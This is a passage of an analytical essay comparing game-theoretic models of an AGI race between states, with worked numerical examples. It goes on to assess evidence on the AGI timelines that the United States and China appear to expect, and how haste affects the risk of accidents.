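Most models of the AGI race give both states the same forecast, so they do not directly show what happens when forecasts differ. Their results still depend on expectations, above all on whether a state thinks its rival is about to move.

### A catastrophe that both states would suffer

Tan's model, in which the decisive move is deployment, gives the most alarming result. A safe AGI system is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a catastrophe that costs it D. The leader also pays a cost I. The payoffs are therefore

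L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state subtracts one from the other to compare leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following once V exceeds the preemption threshold,

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

which does not contain D. The size of the catastrophe does affect the break-even threshold, above which the leader expects to gain something overall:

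[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the chance of a safe system is 0.5, the follower gets no share, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. The preemption threshold is then 20 and the break-even threshold is 120. When the prize is worth between 20 and 120, a state would rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose by leading. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" and argues that rational states will deploy in it. If each state lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the region would stretch from 20 to 1,020. With the original loss of 100, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize reached 220.

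The May 2026 draft of the paper makes a mistake about when this region exists. It gives the condition as

D > [πV(1 − 2S) − I] / (1 − π)

This cannot be right, because it contains V and neither threshold depends on V. When S is zero, the formula tests something else, namely whether a particular prize is below the break-even threshold. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the correct condition from the same payoffs:

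D > IS / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]

If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so any risk of catastrophe creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, D must exceed about 6.7 in the example. The mistake does not affect the thresholds.

### What the rush depends on

A state in the suicide region does better by leading than by following, but it is also possible that neither state deploys. If the prize is worth 60, the payoffs are as follows.

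| What happens | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|
| It deploys first | −30 |
| Its rival deploys first | −50 |
| Neither deploys | 0 |

A state that is certain its rival is about to deploy should go first and lose 30 instead of 50, but if it is certain its rival will hold back, it should hold back too. If it thinks the rival will deploy with probability q, it loses 50q on average by waiting, so deploying is better only if q is above 60 per cent.

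The size of the catastrophe now matters again. If the loss were 200, a state would have to be 80 per cent sure that its rival was about to deploy before deploying itself. If the loss were 1,000, it would have to be 96 per cent sure. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a state unless it is certain that its rival will deploy.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons relies on the same assumption. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that holds back can expect the peace to continue. The formula for the nuclear threshold is the same as the break-even formula for AGI when the follower gets nothing, and it gives 120 in the example. The threshold for AGI is only 20 because Tan assumes that if a state holds back, its rival will deploy.

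Tan defends this by setting the model in a race that has already begun, where the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That may be true of two states that both expect AGI soon, but it is much less likely to be true if one of them thinks AGI is far off. *Against racing to AGI* lists the belief that a rival is racing, or soon will be, among the assumptions needed to justify racing.

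The two thresholds also leave out time. The value of the prize fluctuates in the model, but neither its growth nor its volatility enters the thresholds, and Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research. Leaving out the fluctuations may not matter much if the winner takes everything, since Mason and Weeds found that most of the option value disappears when the follower gets very little. It matters more that waiting makes AGI safer. The next table uses Tan's formula for safety with the earlier learning rate of 0.2 a year and keeps the prize at 60.

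| Years of safety research | Chance of a safe system | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17% | −83 | −83 |
| 3.5 | 50% | −30 | −50 |
| 5.8 | 69% | 0 | −31 |
| 8 | 80% | 18 | −20 |
| 11.5 | 90% | 34 | −10 |

At a 50 per cent chance of safety, the leader would need a little over two more years of research to break even. But the prospect of a profitable deployment later can cause a rush. As in the main example, the threat of being beaten brings the first move forward until leading is no better than following. The first move then comes after only 0.9 years, when both states expect to lose 83.

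This reasoning requires each state to believe that the other could and would deploy so early. If A knows that B cannot have a system ready before year 8, A can continue safety research until just before then and expect to gain 18. Tan similarly argues that if monitoring let a leader verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could put safety first. Tan also warns that monitoring could backfire near the end of a race, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

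A rival known to have long timelines could reassure a leader much as a rival without the capability would, because a government that thinks AGI is fifteen years away is unlikely to be preparing to deploy a system next year.

Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs instead of the expectations. One is to promise the follower a share of the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if this share reaches about 45 per cent, at which point both thresholds are 220. A smaller share delays deployment but may not shrink the region, because it also leaves less for the leader. With a share of 20 per cent, the region runs from 33 to 150, slightly wider than before. The other remedy is a deposit that the leader would forfeit by deploying without an independent safety certificate. For states to wait as long as a planner would, the deposit would have to be 200, or twice each state's loss from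 a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put up such a sum for a global catastrophe.

### Believing oneself the safer side

Tan does allow for disagreement about safety. A state that thinks its own system would be the safer one expects to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by leading. If the follower gets no share, the advantage of leading over following is

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

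Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a state puts its own chance of building a safe system at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45, its preemption threshold falls from 20 to 10. If it puts the rival's chance at 0.4, the threshold falls to zero, so it would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worthless. When a state thinks it is more likely than its rival to build a safe system, a greater fear of catastrophe makes it more eager to go first.

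Each state can believe it is safer than its rival, although they cannot both be right. Disagreement about safety can therefore make both want to go first, whereas disagreement about timing usually leaves one of them content to wait. A state that thought its rival was safer would be more willing to follow. If it put the rival's chance at 0.6, its preemption threshold would rise to 40.

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would be unlikely to slow the race. It might persuade both states that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this would not change how leading compares with following, and it would increase the saviour premium. This conclusion is too pessimistic for equally safe states that are unsure whether their rival will deploy, because a higher estimate of D means they must be more certain of the rival's deployment to deploy themselves. The saviour premium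 also depends on the rival's intentions, since deploying first prevents nothing if the rival was going to hold back.

### When a rival can respond to restraint

In other models, the danger of a shared disaster does restrain the players, because each can see and respond to what the other is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type they study. When the risk is moderate, the firms may race or keep to a safe pace. When it is high, only the safe pace is an equilibrium.

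Suppose that profits grow by 4 per cent a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 2 per cent a year without any danger. Both are then better off racing only if the risk of disaster from racing is below 2 per cent a year. Whether they slow down also depends on how much either could gain by pulling ahead.

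The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* cannot restart after stopping, but each can see at once if the other has stopped. Once its rival has stopped, a firm gains from further development only while this raises its profits by a larger percentage each year than the risk of disaster that year. If another year of work would add 5 per cent to profits but carry a 6 per cent risk, the firm stops. If both firms are still racing at that point, each knows that the other will stop as soon as it does, so neither races beyond that point. A greater risk makes that point come sooner. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium again.

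Tan reaches the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh about the size of the risk because their models assume different things about what a rival will do. In Tan's model, a state that holds back can expect its rival to deploy, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the right moment can expect its rival to stop too.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared danger could lead to cooperation. In the basic model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not do what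 its developers intend.

### A race that could end in any round

Abraham and colleagues come closest to a model of timelines. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. Suppose getting AGI first is worth 100 more than getting it second. If only one country accelerates, it has an 80 per cent chance of being first. Otherwise, each has a 50 per cent chance. If either accelerates, AGI arrives in a more dangerous form, which lowers each country's payoff by 10.

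If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, accelerating alone improves a country's chances by 30 percentage points, which raises its payoff by 30, or by 20 after subtracting the harm from the extra danger. If the rival is already accelerating, accelerating too raises the country's payoff by the full 30, because the rival has already created the danger. The same cancellation occurs in Tan's model. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had stayed at baseline. If the danger reduced each country's payoff by more than 30, both staying at baseline would also be an equilibrium.

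In the repeated version of the game, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, h. In rounds when it doesn't arrive, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose a country that accelerates earns 5 less per round than it would at baseline if its rival is at baseline, and 3 less if its rival is accelerating. It might, for example, have to move chips and staff away from profitable products. In the simplest case, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Accelerating is then the better reply to a rival at baseline if

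20h > 5(1 − h)

and the better reply to an accelerating rival if

30h > 3(1 − h)

Whatever its rival does, a country accelerates if it puts the chance of AGI above 20 per cent per round and stays at baseline if it puts the chance below about 9 per cent. In between, it does the same as its rival.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the benefits, the risks and the chance of AGI, and they leave differing perceptions to future work. The following extension uses their equations but is not one of their results. Suppose country A puts the chance of AGI at 40 per cent per round, country B puts it at 5 per cent, and neither changes its mind.

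| State | Rival's pace | Expected gain from accelerating | Expected loss of interim returns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | 8 | 3 | Accelerate |
| A | Accelerated | 12 | 1.8 | Accelerate |
| B | Baseline | 1 | 4.75 | Baseline |
| B | Accelerated | 1.5 | 2.85 | Baseline |

The result is a one-sided race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will, but B is an exception because it expects so many rounds of lost returns before AGI arrives. Each state's best choice in this game does not depend on its rival, so misjudging the rival's timelines would do no harm, though it could in the preemption game.

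If each round lasts a year, A expects AGI in two and a half years on average and B in twenty. The result is the same for the two governments described at the start, which expect AGI in three years and in fifteen. But if B put the chance at 15 per cent a year, an average wait of about seven years, it would accelerate because A did. If A had also put the chance at 15 per cent, both could have stayed at baseline. A state with moderately long timelines can thus end up in a race it would not have started.

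The sceptic's restraint also depends on the size of the prize and on the interim returns it would give up by joining the race. If getting AGI first were worth 190 more than getting it second, a state that put the chance at 5 per cent would be on the point of joining. With the difference at 100, it would join if doing so reduced its interim returns by less than about 1.6 per round. If a crash programme paid for itself by producing better products along the way, long timelines would be no reason to hold back.

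B would also be unhappy if only A accelerated. If an accelerating country earns the same interim returns whatever its rival does, B expects to be 78 worse off than if both had stayed at baseline. It expects to lose 30 from its lower chance of being first, 10 from the added danger and 38 from weaker interim returns over many rounds. B may therefore look for other ways to stop A, possibly including a preventive attack.

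One way to restrain a rival is to threaten to race if it does. Abraham and colleagues analyse a strategy in which both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. With the same numbers, this threat could restrain two states that both put the chance of AGI at 40 per cent, because each would expect to get 5.5 more by continuing to cooperate than by accelerating first. But if B puts the chance at 5 per cent, it would rather stay at baseline than carry out the threat, and A can work this out. Long timelines therefore weaken B's power to deter A, although a threat to accelerate for only a few rounds might still be credible if it would bring A back to baseline.

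The model makes two simplifications that could change these results. Accelerating affects who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives, and the states don't revise their forecasts as time passes. If A were right that AGI had a 40 per cent chance of arriving in each round, there would be only an 8 per cent chance of five rounds passing without it, so a reasonable government would probably have revised its forecast by then.

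### The frontrunner and the laggard

In the models so far, the two states have been equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of them a lead. The states are competing to build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. The frontrunner and the laggard each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to pause and maximise safety. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers.

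A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The next table, calculated from their formulas, shows how the outcome depends on the harm from a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Between the two levels | Both pause if it costs more than |
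|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | Both race or both pause | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | Both race or both pause | 4.3 |
| 88% | 1.4 | Only the frontrunner pauses | 3.6 |

In the middle range of the first two rows, each state is willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. In the bottom row, the frontrunner is so likely to win that it would rather proceed safely, even if the laggard races. The laggard takes advantage of this to try to overtake. So in this model the laggard can race alone even though both states have the same beliefs.

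A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to reach. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, two level rivals could both pause once the harm from a catastrophe reached 0.8 times the value of a safe win, compared with 1.6 times in the table.

Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence can be built encourages racing. They represent uncertainty by σ, which is 0.1 in the table. Doubling it to 0.2 makes restraint much easier for evenly matched rivals. Both can then pause if a catastrophe is at least 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, and pausing becomes the only stable outcome at 2.2 times, compared with 8.9 times when σ is 0.1.

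But in the equations, σ measures how much the winner depends on luck instead of capability and speed. It doesn't measure doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, because one of the two states always wins. A state that races while an equal rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning when σ is 0.1, and 68 per cent when it is 0.2. So in the model, states race more when a burst of speed is more likely to decide the outcome.

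Doubt about feasibility is different, because a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence was impossible would halve both the expected benefits and the expected dangers of racing, leaving the best choice unchanged. Such doubt would discourage racing only if racing caused some loss even when nobody succeeded. The extension of the RAND game includes such a loss, that of interim returns, and there the more confident state does race more. The claim that certainty encourages racing is therefore plausible, but it depends on a loss that the model of frontrunner and laggard leaves out.

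Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact that both states know, and suggest that later work could let each state have its own belief about it.

### Why the laggard might pause

Arguably, the state that is behind should stop first. If it cannot win, continuing to race only pressures the leader to spend less time on safety. If the laggard pauses, it still loses the race but is less likely to suffer a catastrophe.

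The formulas of Roussel and colleagues can be used to test this. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both chose alike, and a catastrophe costs as much as a safe win is worth. In hundredths of a safe win, the payoffs to the frontrunner and the laggard, in that order, are

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 88, 12 | 57, 26 |
| Frontrunner races | 68, −12 | 60, −5 |

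When the two states choose at the same time, the laggard does better by racing, whatever the frontrunner does. The frontrunner therefore races too, and the payoffs are 60 for the frontrunner and −5 for the laggard. But if the laggard can pause first, visibly and permanently, the frontrunner's best reply is to pause too, which raises the payoffs to 88 and 12.

The laggard does not have to be certain that the frontrunner will pause too. Compared with a full race, pausing first leaves the laggard 7 worse off, at −12, if the frontrunner keeps racing, and 17 better off if the frontrunner follows. So pausing first is worthwhile if the laggard thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the frontrunner will follow. If the laggard had no hope of winning, even a tiny chance would be enough.

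The argument works only if the laggard has little chance of catching up at current speeds and does not expect the leader to slow down voluntarily for long enough to be overtaken. The laggard must also prefer a safe victory by its rival to a catastrophe, and a government that saw its rival as an intolerable threat might not. Finally, second place must be worth little, because the laggard has a reason to continue if having a slightly weaker system a year later would still bring great benefits or help it defend itself.

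Once the leader has paused, the laggard would gain by secretly starting again, since its payoff would rise from 12 to 26. The leader will therefore pause only if it can detect this and resume in time to stay ahead. It must also believe that no sudden breakthrough during the pause could let the laggard overtake it.

A laggard's timelines affect whether it will accept that it has lost. If it expects AGI in three years, a large shortage of chips may look decisive. If it expects AGI in fifteen, it expects to have time to build factories and train more researchers, so it may see no reason to give up. The argument is most likely to persuade a laggard that expects AGI soon. A laggard with long timelines might stay out of the race anyway, because it sees no hurry. In the example, the frontrunner would respond to that restraint as it would to a deliberate pause, provided it believed the restraint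 would last.

Some evidence suggests that people who are behind tend to do the opposite. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' willingness to develop unsafely depended on their position in the race and on what had happened earlier. Once one competitor had acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so. These findings come from exploratory analyses of participants who were not governments, but the findings fit the common fear that a state will neglect safety when it starts to lose.

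In the restrained equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader pauses if it has got too far ahead of safety research. Only the most advanced technology creates a risk of disaster in that model, so the follower adds no danger until it catches up. The leader can pause because it expects the follower to slow down once it has caught up. A state that expected its rival to race on past it would have much less reason to pause.

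## What the United States and China appear to expect

A one-sided race requires one state that expects AGI soon and another that expects it much later. Many commentators describe the United States and China this way, but they often compare statements by American company heads with Chinese planning documents. Governments, laboratory leaders and investors in the same country can expect different things. Actions are also better evidence of expectations than interviews, because a government or investor loses more by acting on a wrong forecast than a speaker does by stating one.

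### American laboratories and investors

The shortest timelines come from people who run laboratories. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) reports that in October 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecast AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is a high bar. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), lists his earlier forecasts. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and about two months later he expected it in three to five. The midpoint of his range then moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029 in about four months.

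These forecasts are only words, and companies can gain from making AGI sound close and from exaggerating the competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

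Investors have more to lose from being wrong. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes historic levels of American investment justified by productivity gains that investors expect soon. Excluding information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. But a data centre can earn money from ordinary customers as soon as it opens, so its owners need not expect AGI.

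Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund links money to a forecast more closely. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched it soon after publishing a widely read essay about a race to AGI. According to Transformer, the fund manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Even these investments could do well in a long AI boom that never reached AGI.

### Washington

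Short timelines gained influence in the Biden administration after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Transformer reports that officials adopted several ideas together: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. The last idea concerns the payoff itself rather than when it will come.

The administration's main response was to restrict China's access to advanced chips. This is stronger evidence of its expectations than a speech, because it cost American companies sales. The policy also makes most sense if AGI arrives before China can make enough good chips of its own. But the first sweeping controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and an administration with no view about AGI could have wanted them for ordinary military reasons.

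The Trump administration has been less consistent. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Someone who holds this view has less reason to keep chips from China, and the administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing either.

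President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which again concerns the size of the prize, not when it will arrive. The government's new vocabulary doesn't reveal its timelines either. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. An American official who uses the new term may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

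The American evidence is clearest for laboratory leaders, fairly strong for investors, and mixed for the government. The administration's view may also have changed since Krishnan's remark, which predates the events of the autumn.

### The case that Beijing puts application first

Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, argues that China's strategy serves long-term development goals rather than a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The main evidence is China's "AI+" initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, which does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a goal of integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030.

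China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On that view, a country gains by using the technology widely and can tolerate being a year or two behind its inventor. This implies that the follower's payoff, F, is high, which a government could believe whether it expected AGI in three years or fifteen.

Investment is consistent with this. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese share prices are a poor guide to timelines, because the country's industrial policy promotes fierce competition, which holds down profits and valuations. CSIS notes that on 2 January 2026, four big Chinese technology companies (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi) were together worth less than Tesla.

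Some Chinese scholars also doubt the American bet. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. Jiang Yuhao, whose essay ChinaTechNews summarises, argues that heavy spending on AI has done little for productivity outside the technology sector. The Chinese government may not share these views.

The case for application first rests on fewer independent judgements than it seems. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh to support their conclusion that China is not obviously racing. They also cite *Is China racing to AGI?*, an article from the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2025, which is now old given how fast opinion on the question is changing.

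### The case that this is changing

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and in 2017 outsiders could safely read it that way in official plans. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that reading harder to defend now, because the Five-Year Plan published in 2026 treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. However, the plan only promises to "explore development paths" for AGI.

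Chinese laboratory leaders are more direct. In January 2026, senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that ChinaTalk covered in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In November, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considered self-improving AI a very plain idea.

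Their picture of AGI still differs from the usual American one. The Chinese scientists ChinaTalk discusses do not generally expect software to improve itself in a rapid loop. Some prominent researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, these companies may expect human-level AI fairly soon but not expect whichever country builds it first to pull far ahead.

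Officials and party journals have also begun to write about these possibilities. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes AI as moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu 2026). But the stated aim is to lead in industrial applications, and Yu expects Chinese developers to catch up on key technologies within one or two rounds of new models. A government that shared that expectation would see little danger in following.

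In November, an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called an earlier *Qiushi* piece with the same warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some read the Chinese phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

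People can also warn about AGI without forecasting when it will come. The *Qiushi* article gives no date, and neither does 范 (2026), *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, in which Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under China's industry ministry, asks whether society needs AGI at all. Fan answers that AGI is worth having only if people can monitor, trace and restrain what it does. Someone could hold that view whether they expected AGI in two years or in twenty.

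Other officials seem to worry more about nearer dangers. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that others could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China". That month, Beijing also dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A government might react this way because it thinks the danger is remote, or because it expects the payoff soon and suspects the warnings are a trick.

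Some Chinese analysts also appear to think second place would be intolerable. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*, reports an academic's warning that China must reform how it innovates or risk a decline in power that could affect its leverage over Taiwan. If Beijing came to agree, it would have reason to race even if it did not expect the payoff any sooner, like the sceptic in the earlier example that put a very low value on following.

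### Long timelines or too few chips?

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* infers China's beliefs about superintelligence from its behaviour. It describes a "fast follow" plan, in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models one or two years behind America's, and try to win by applying them better. It argues that a government that believed in superintelligence could not be so relaxed about that gap. The post's account of the plan rests mostly on personal conversations.

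The gap of one or two years between the United States and China may reflect what China is able to build rather than what its leaders expect. By the post's figures, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which is enough to explain the gap. China has plenty of electricity, but VandeHei reports that its main chip maker, Huawei, is far behind Nvidia despite help from the state.

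A shortage of chips makes Beijing's restraint weaker evidence that it has long timelines. Suppose an observer initially thinks Beijing is equally likely to have short or long timelines, and that a government with long timelines would certainly hold back. If a government with short timelines and plenty of chips would hold back only 20 per cent of the time, seeing restraint should raise the observer's estimated probability of long timelines from 50 to 83 per cent. If a shortage of chips would make such a government hold back 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 56 per cent.

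In the main example, too, a rival could not tell a state that expected AGI much later from one whose handicap was too large for it ever to want to lead.

Some behaviour is more revealing than restraint alone.

| What Beijing does | If it expects AGI late | If it expects AGI soon but lacks chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allows a large gap in data centres | Likely | Likely |
| Encourages cheap, efficient models | Likely | Likely |
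| Leaves chips spread among many companies | Likely | Less likely |
| Gives AGI its own track in the Five-Year Plan | Less likely | Likely |

The dispersal of China's chips is probably the best evidence that Beijing expects AGI to be far off. A government that expected AGI soon and had few chips would have a strong reason to pool them, but Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to do so. This evidence is not decisive, because American companies are also pursuing AGI separately, and even a pooled Chinese effort might be too small to win.

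Chinese authors give both explanations. Yang Jianlei, writing in a party journal in June, presents AI as a tool rather than a new kind of mind, which suggests modest expectations. But Yang also says, in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (杨 2026), that dependence on foreign training chips is a bottleneck, and that outside pressure can push China off the Western path of piling up computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's policy.

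China's policy could also change with circumstances. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 Beijing has shifted between promoting and controlling AI depending on how it sees China's technological position and economy. Its present approach is therefore not good evidence that it has settled on the view that AGI is far away.

Sales of American chips may provide a better test. Astral Codex Ten cites projections that the United States would add 10 to 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on the amount of smuggling, but only about twice as much if it allowed large chip exports. If China received chips on that scale and devoted them to a national AGI project, a shortage of chips had probably been holding it back. If it used them mostly to run AI in factories and offices, it more likely expects AGI to take a long time or places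 a high value on following.

China may be holding back because it lacks chips or because it doubts that the payoff is near. The reason may make little difference to the United States at first, since either one lets it take more time. But new chips could bring China into the race if it already believes the payoff is near, whereas a sceptical China would join only after changing its mind.

### Could Beijing be hiding its expectations?

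A state that expects the payoff soon has reason to hide it, so public calm in Beijing is weak evidence that China expects a long wait. Official writing may be especially uninformative, since writers in party journals have reason to repeat the government's line that AI should remain a tool.

A crash programme would be harder to hide than a belief. A project on the scale of the largest American ones would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of power, and outsiders can estimate the capacity of large data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet has the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. But China could quietly fund research into a cheaper route to AGI, and outsiders might not notice until it worked.

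Any difference in expectations is unlikely to come from ignorance of American forecasts. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported Hassabis's new forecast in detail in October. If Chinese leaders still expect AGI much later, they probably disagree with such forecasts, although they may also suspect that American laboratories have private evidence.

### Which case fits best

The two governments best fit the earlier case in which one state has shorter timelines than the other, though there are signs that their timelines are converging. Washington is divided, but more likely than not it expects AGI sooner than Beijing does. The size of the gap is unknown because none of these Chinese officials gives a date. Nothing here supports a gap as large as three years versus fifteen, and much of China's restraint could come from a chip shortage or a belief that second place is tolerable, rather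 than from longer timelines.

The gap in expectations between the two countries' laboratory leaders looks narrower. Both groups are working towards AGI and talk openly about AI that improves itself, although the Chinese leaders seem to expect a slower process after that. If they persuade their government, both states will expect the earlier date, which would create a risk of collision. The evidence that this has begun is recent and consists mostly of statements, which Beijing has not yet backed with a large change in spending or policy.

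## Whether a one-sided rush is more dangerous than a shared one

A one-sided rush may be safer than a race that both states have joined, yet more dangerous than both of them waiting. The answer also depends on the kind of danger: an accident caused by haste, an attack by one state on the other's programme, or a winner with no close competitor using AGI to dominate everyone else.

### Accidents from haste

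Suppose that a first move in year t ends in disaster, such as a permanent loss of control over an AI system, with probability

0.5 · e^(−0.2t)

Each year of waiting then cuts the risk by about 18 per cent, the same rate of learning as in the example for Tan's model. The next table applies this formula to the first-move dates from the main example.

| When the two states expect the peak | First move | Chance of disaster |
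|---|---|---|
| Both in year 6 | Year 1 | 41% |
| Both in year 10 | Year 5 | 18% |
| One in year 6, the other in year 10 | Just before year 5 | 18% |
| The same, but the sceptic comes round in year 3 | Year 3 | 27% |
| Both in year 3 | At once | 50% |
| One in year 3, the other in year 15 | Year 3 | 27% |
| Both in year 15 | Year 10 | 7% |

A one-sided race is safer here than a race between two states with short timelines, because the state that rushes has no reason to start before its rival becomes a threat. When the expected peaks are in years 6 and 10, the one-sided race is as safe as a contest between two states with long timelines. When the peaks are in years 3 and 15, it is about four times as dangerous as a contest between two states with long timelines.

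The table counts only the first programme to start. If the sceptic comes to share its rival's view in year 3, there is a 35 per cent chance that both states start at once. If each programme then carried an independent 27 per cent risk of disaster, the overall risk would be about 34 per cent.

These figures are only illustrative. The ranking would be the same for any formula in which a later first move is safer, but that assumes someone uses the extra time to make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing, but it sets out one reason to doubt that assumption. Safety research may depend on having advanced systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, researchers learn less in the years before a crash programme. If they learned half as much, the chance of disaster would be 45 per cent for a start in year 1 and 30 per cent for a start in year 5, so the gap would shrink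 from 23 points to 15.

In that case, the time between building an advanced system and relying on it would matter more. A state without a close rival has an advantage here too. If it started in year 5 and could spend two extra years on safety work at the original rate, the risk would fall from 18 to 12 per cent.

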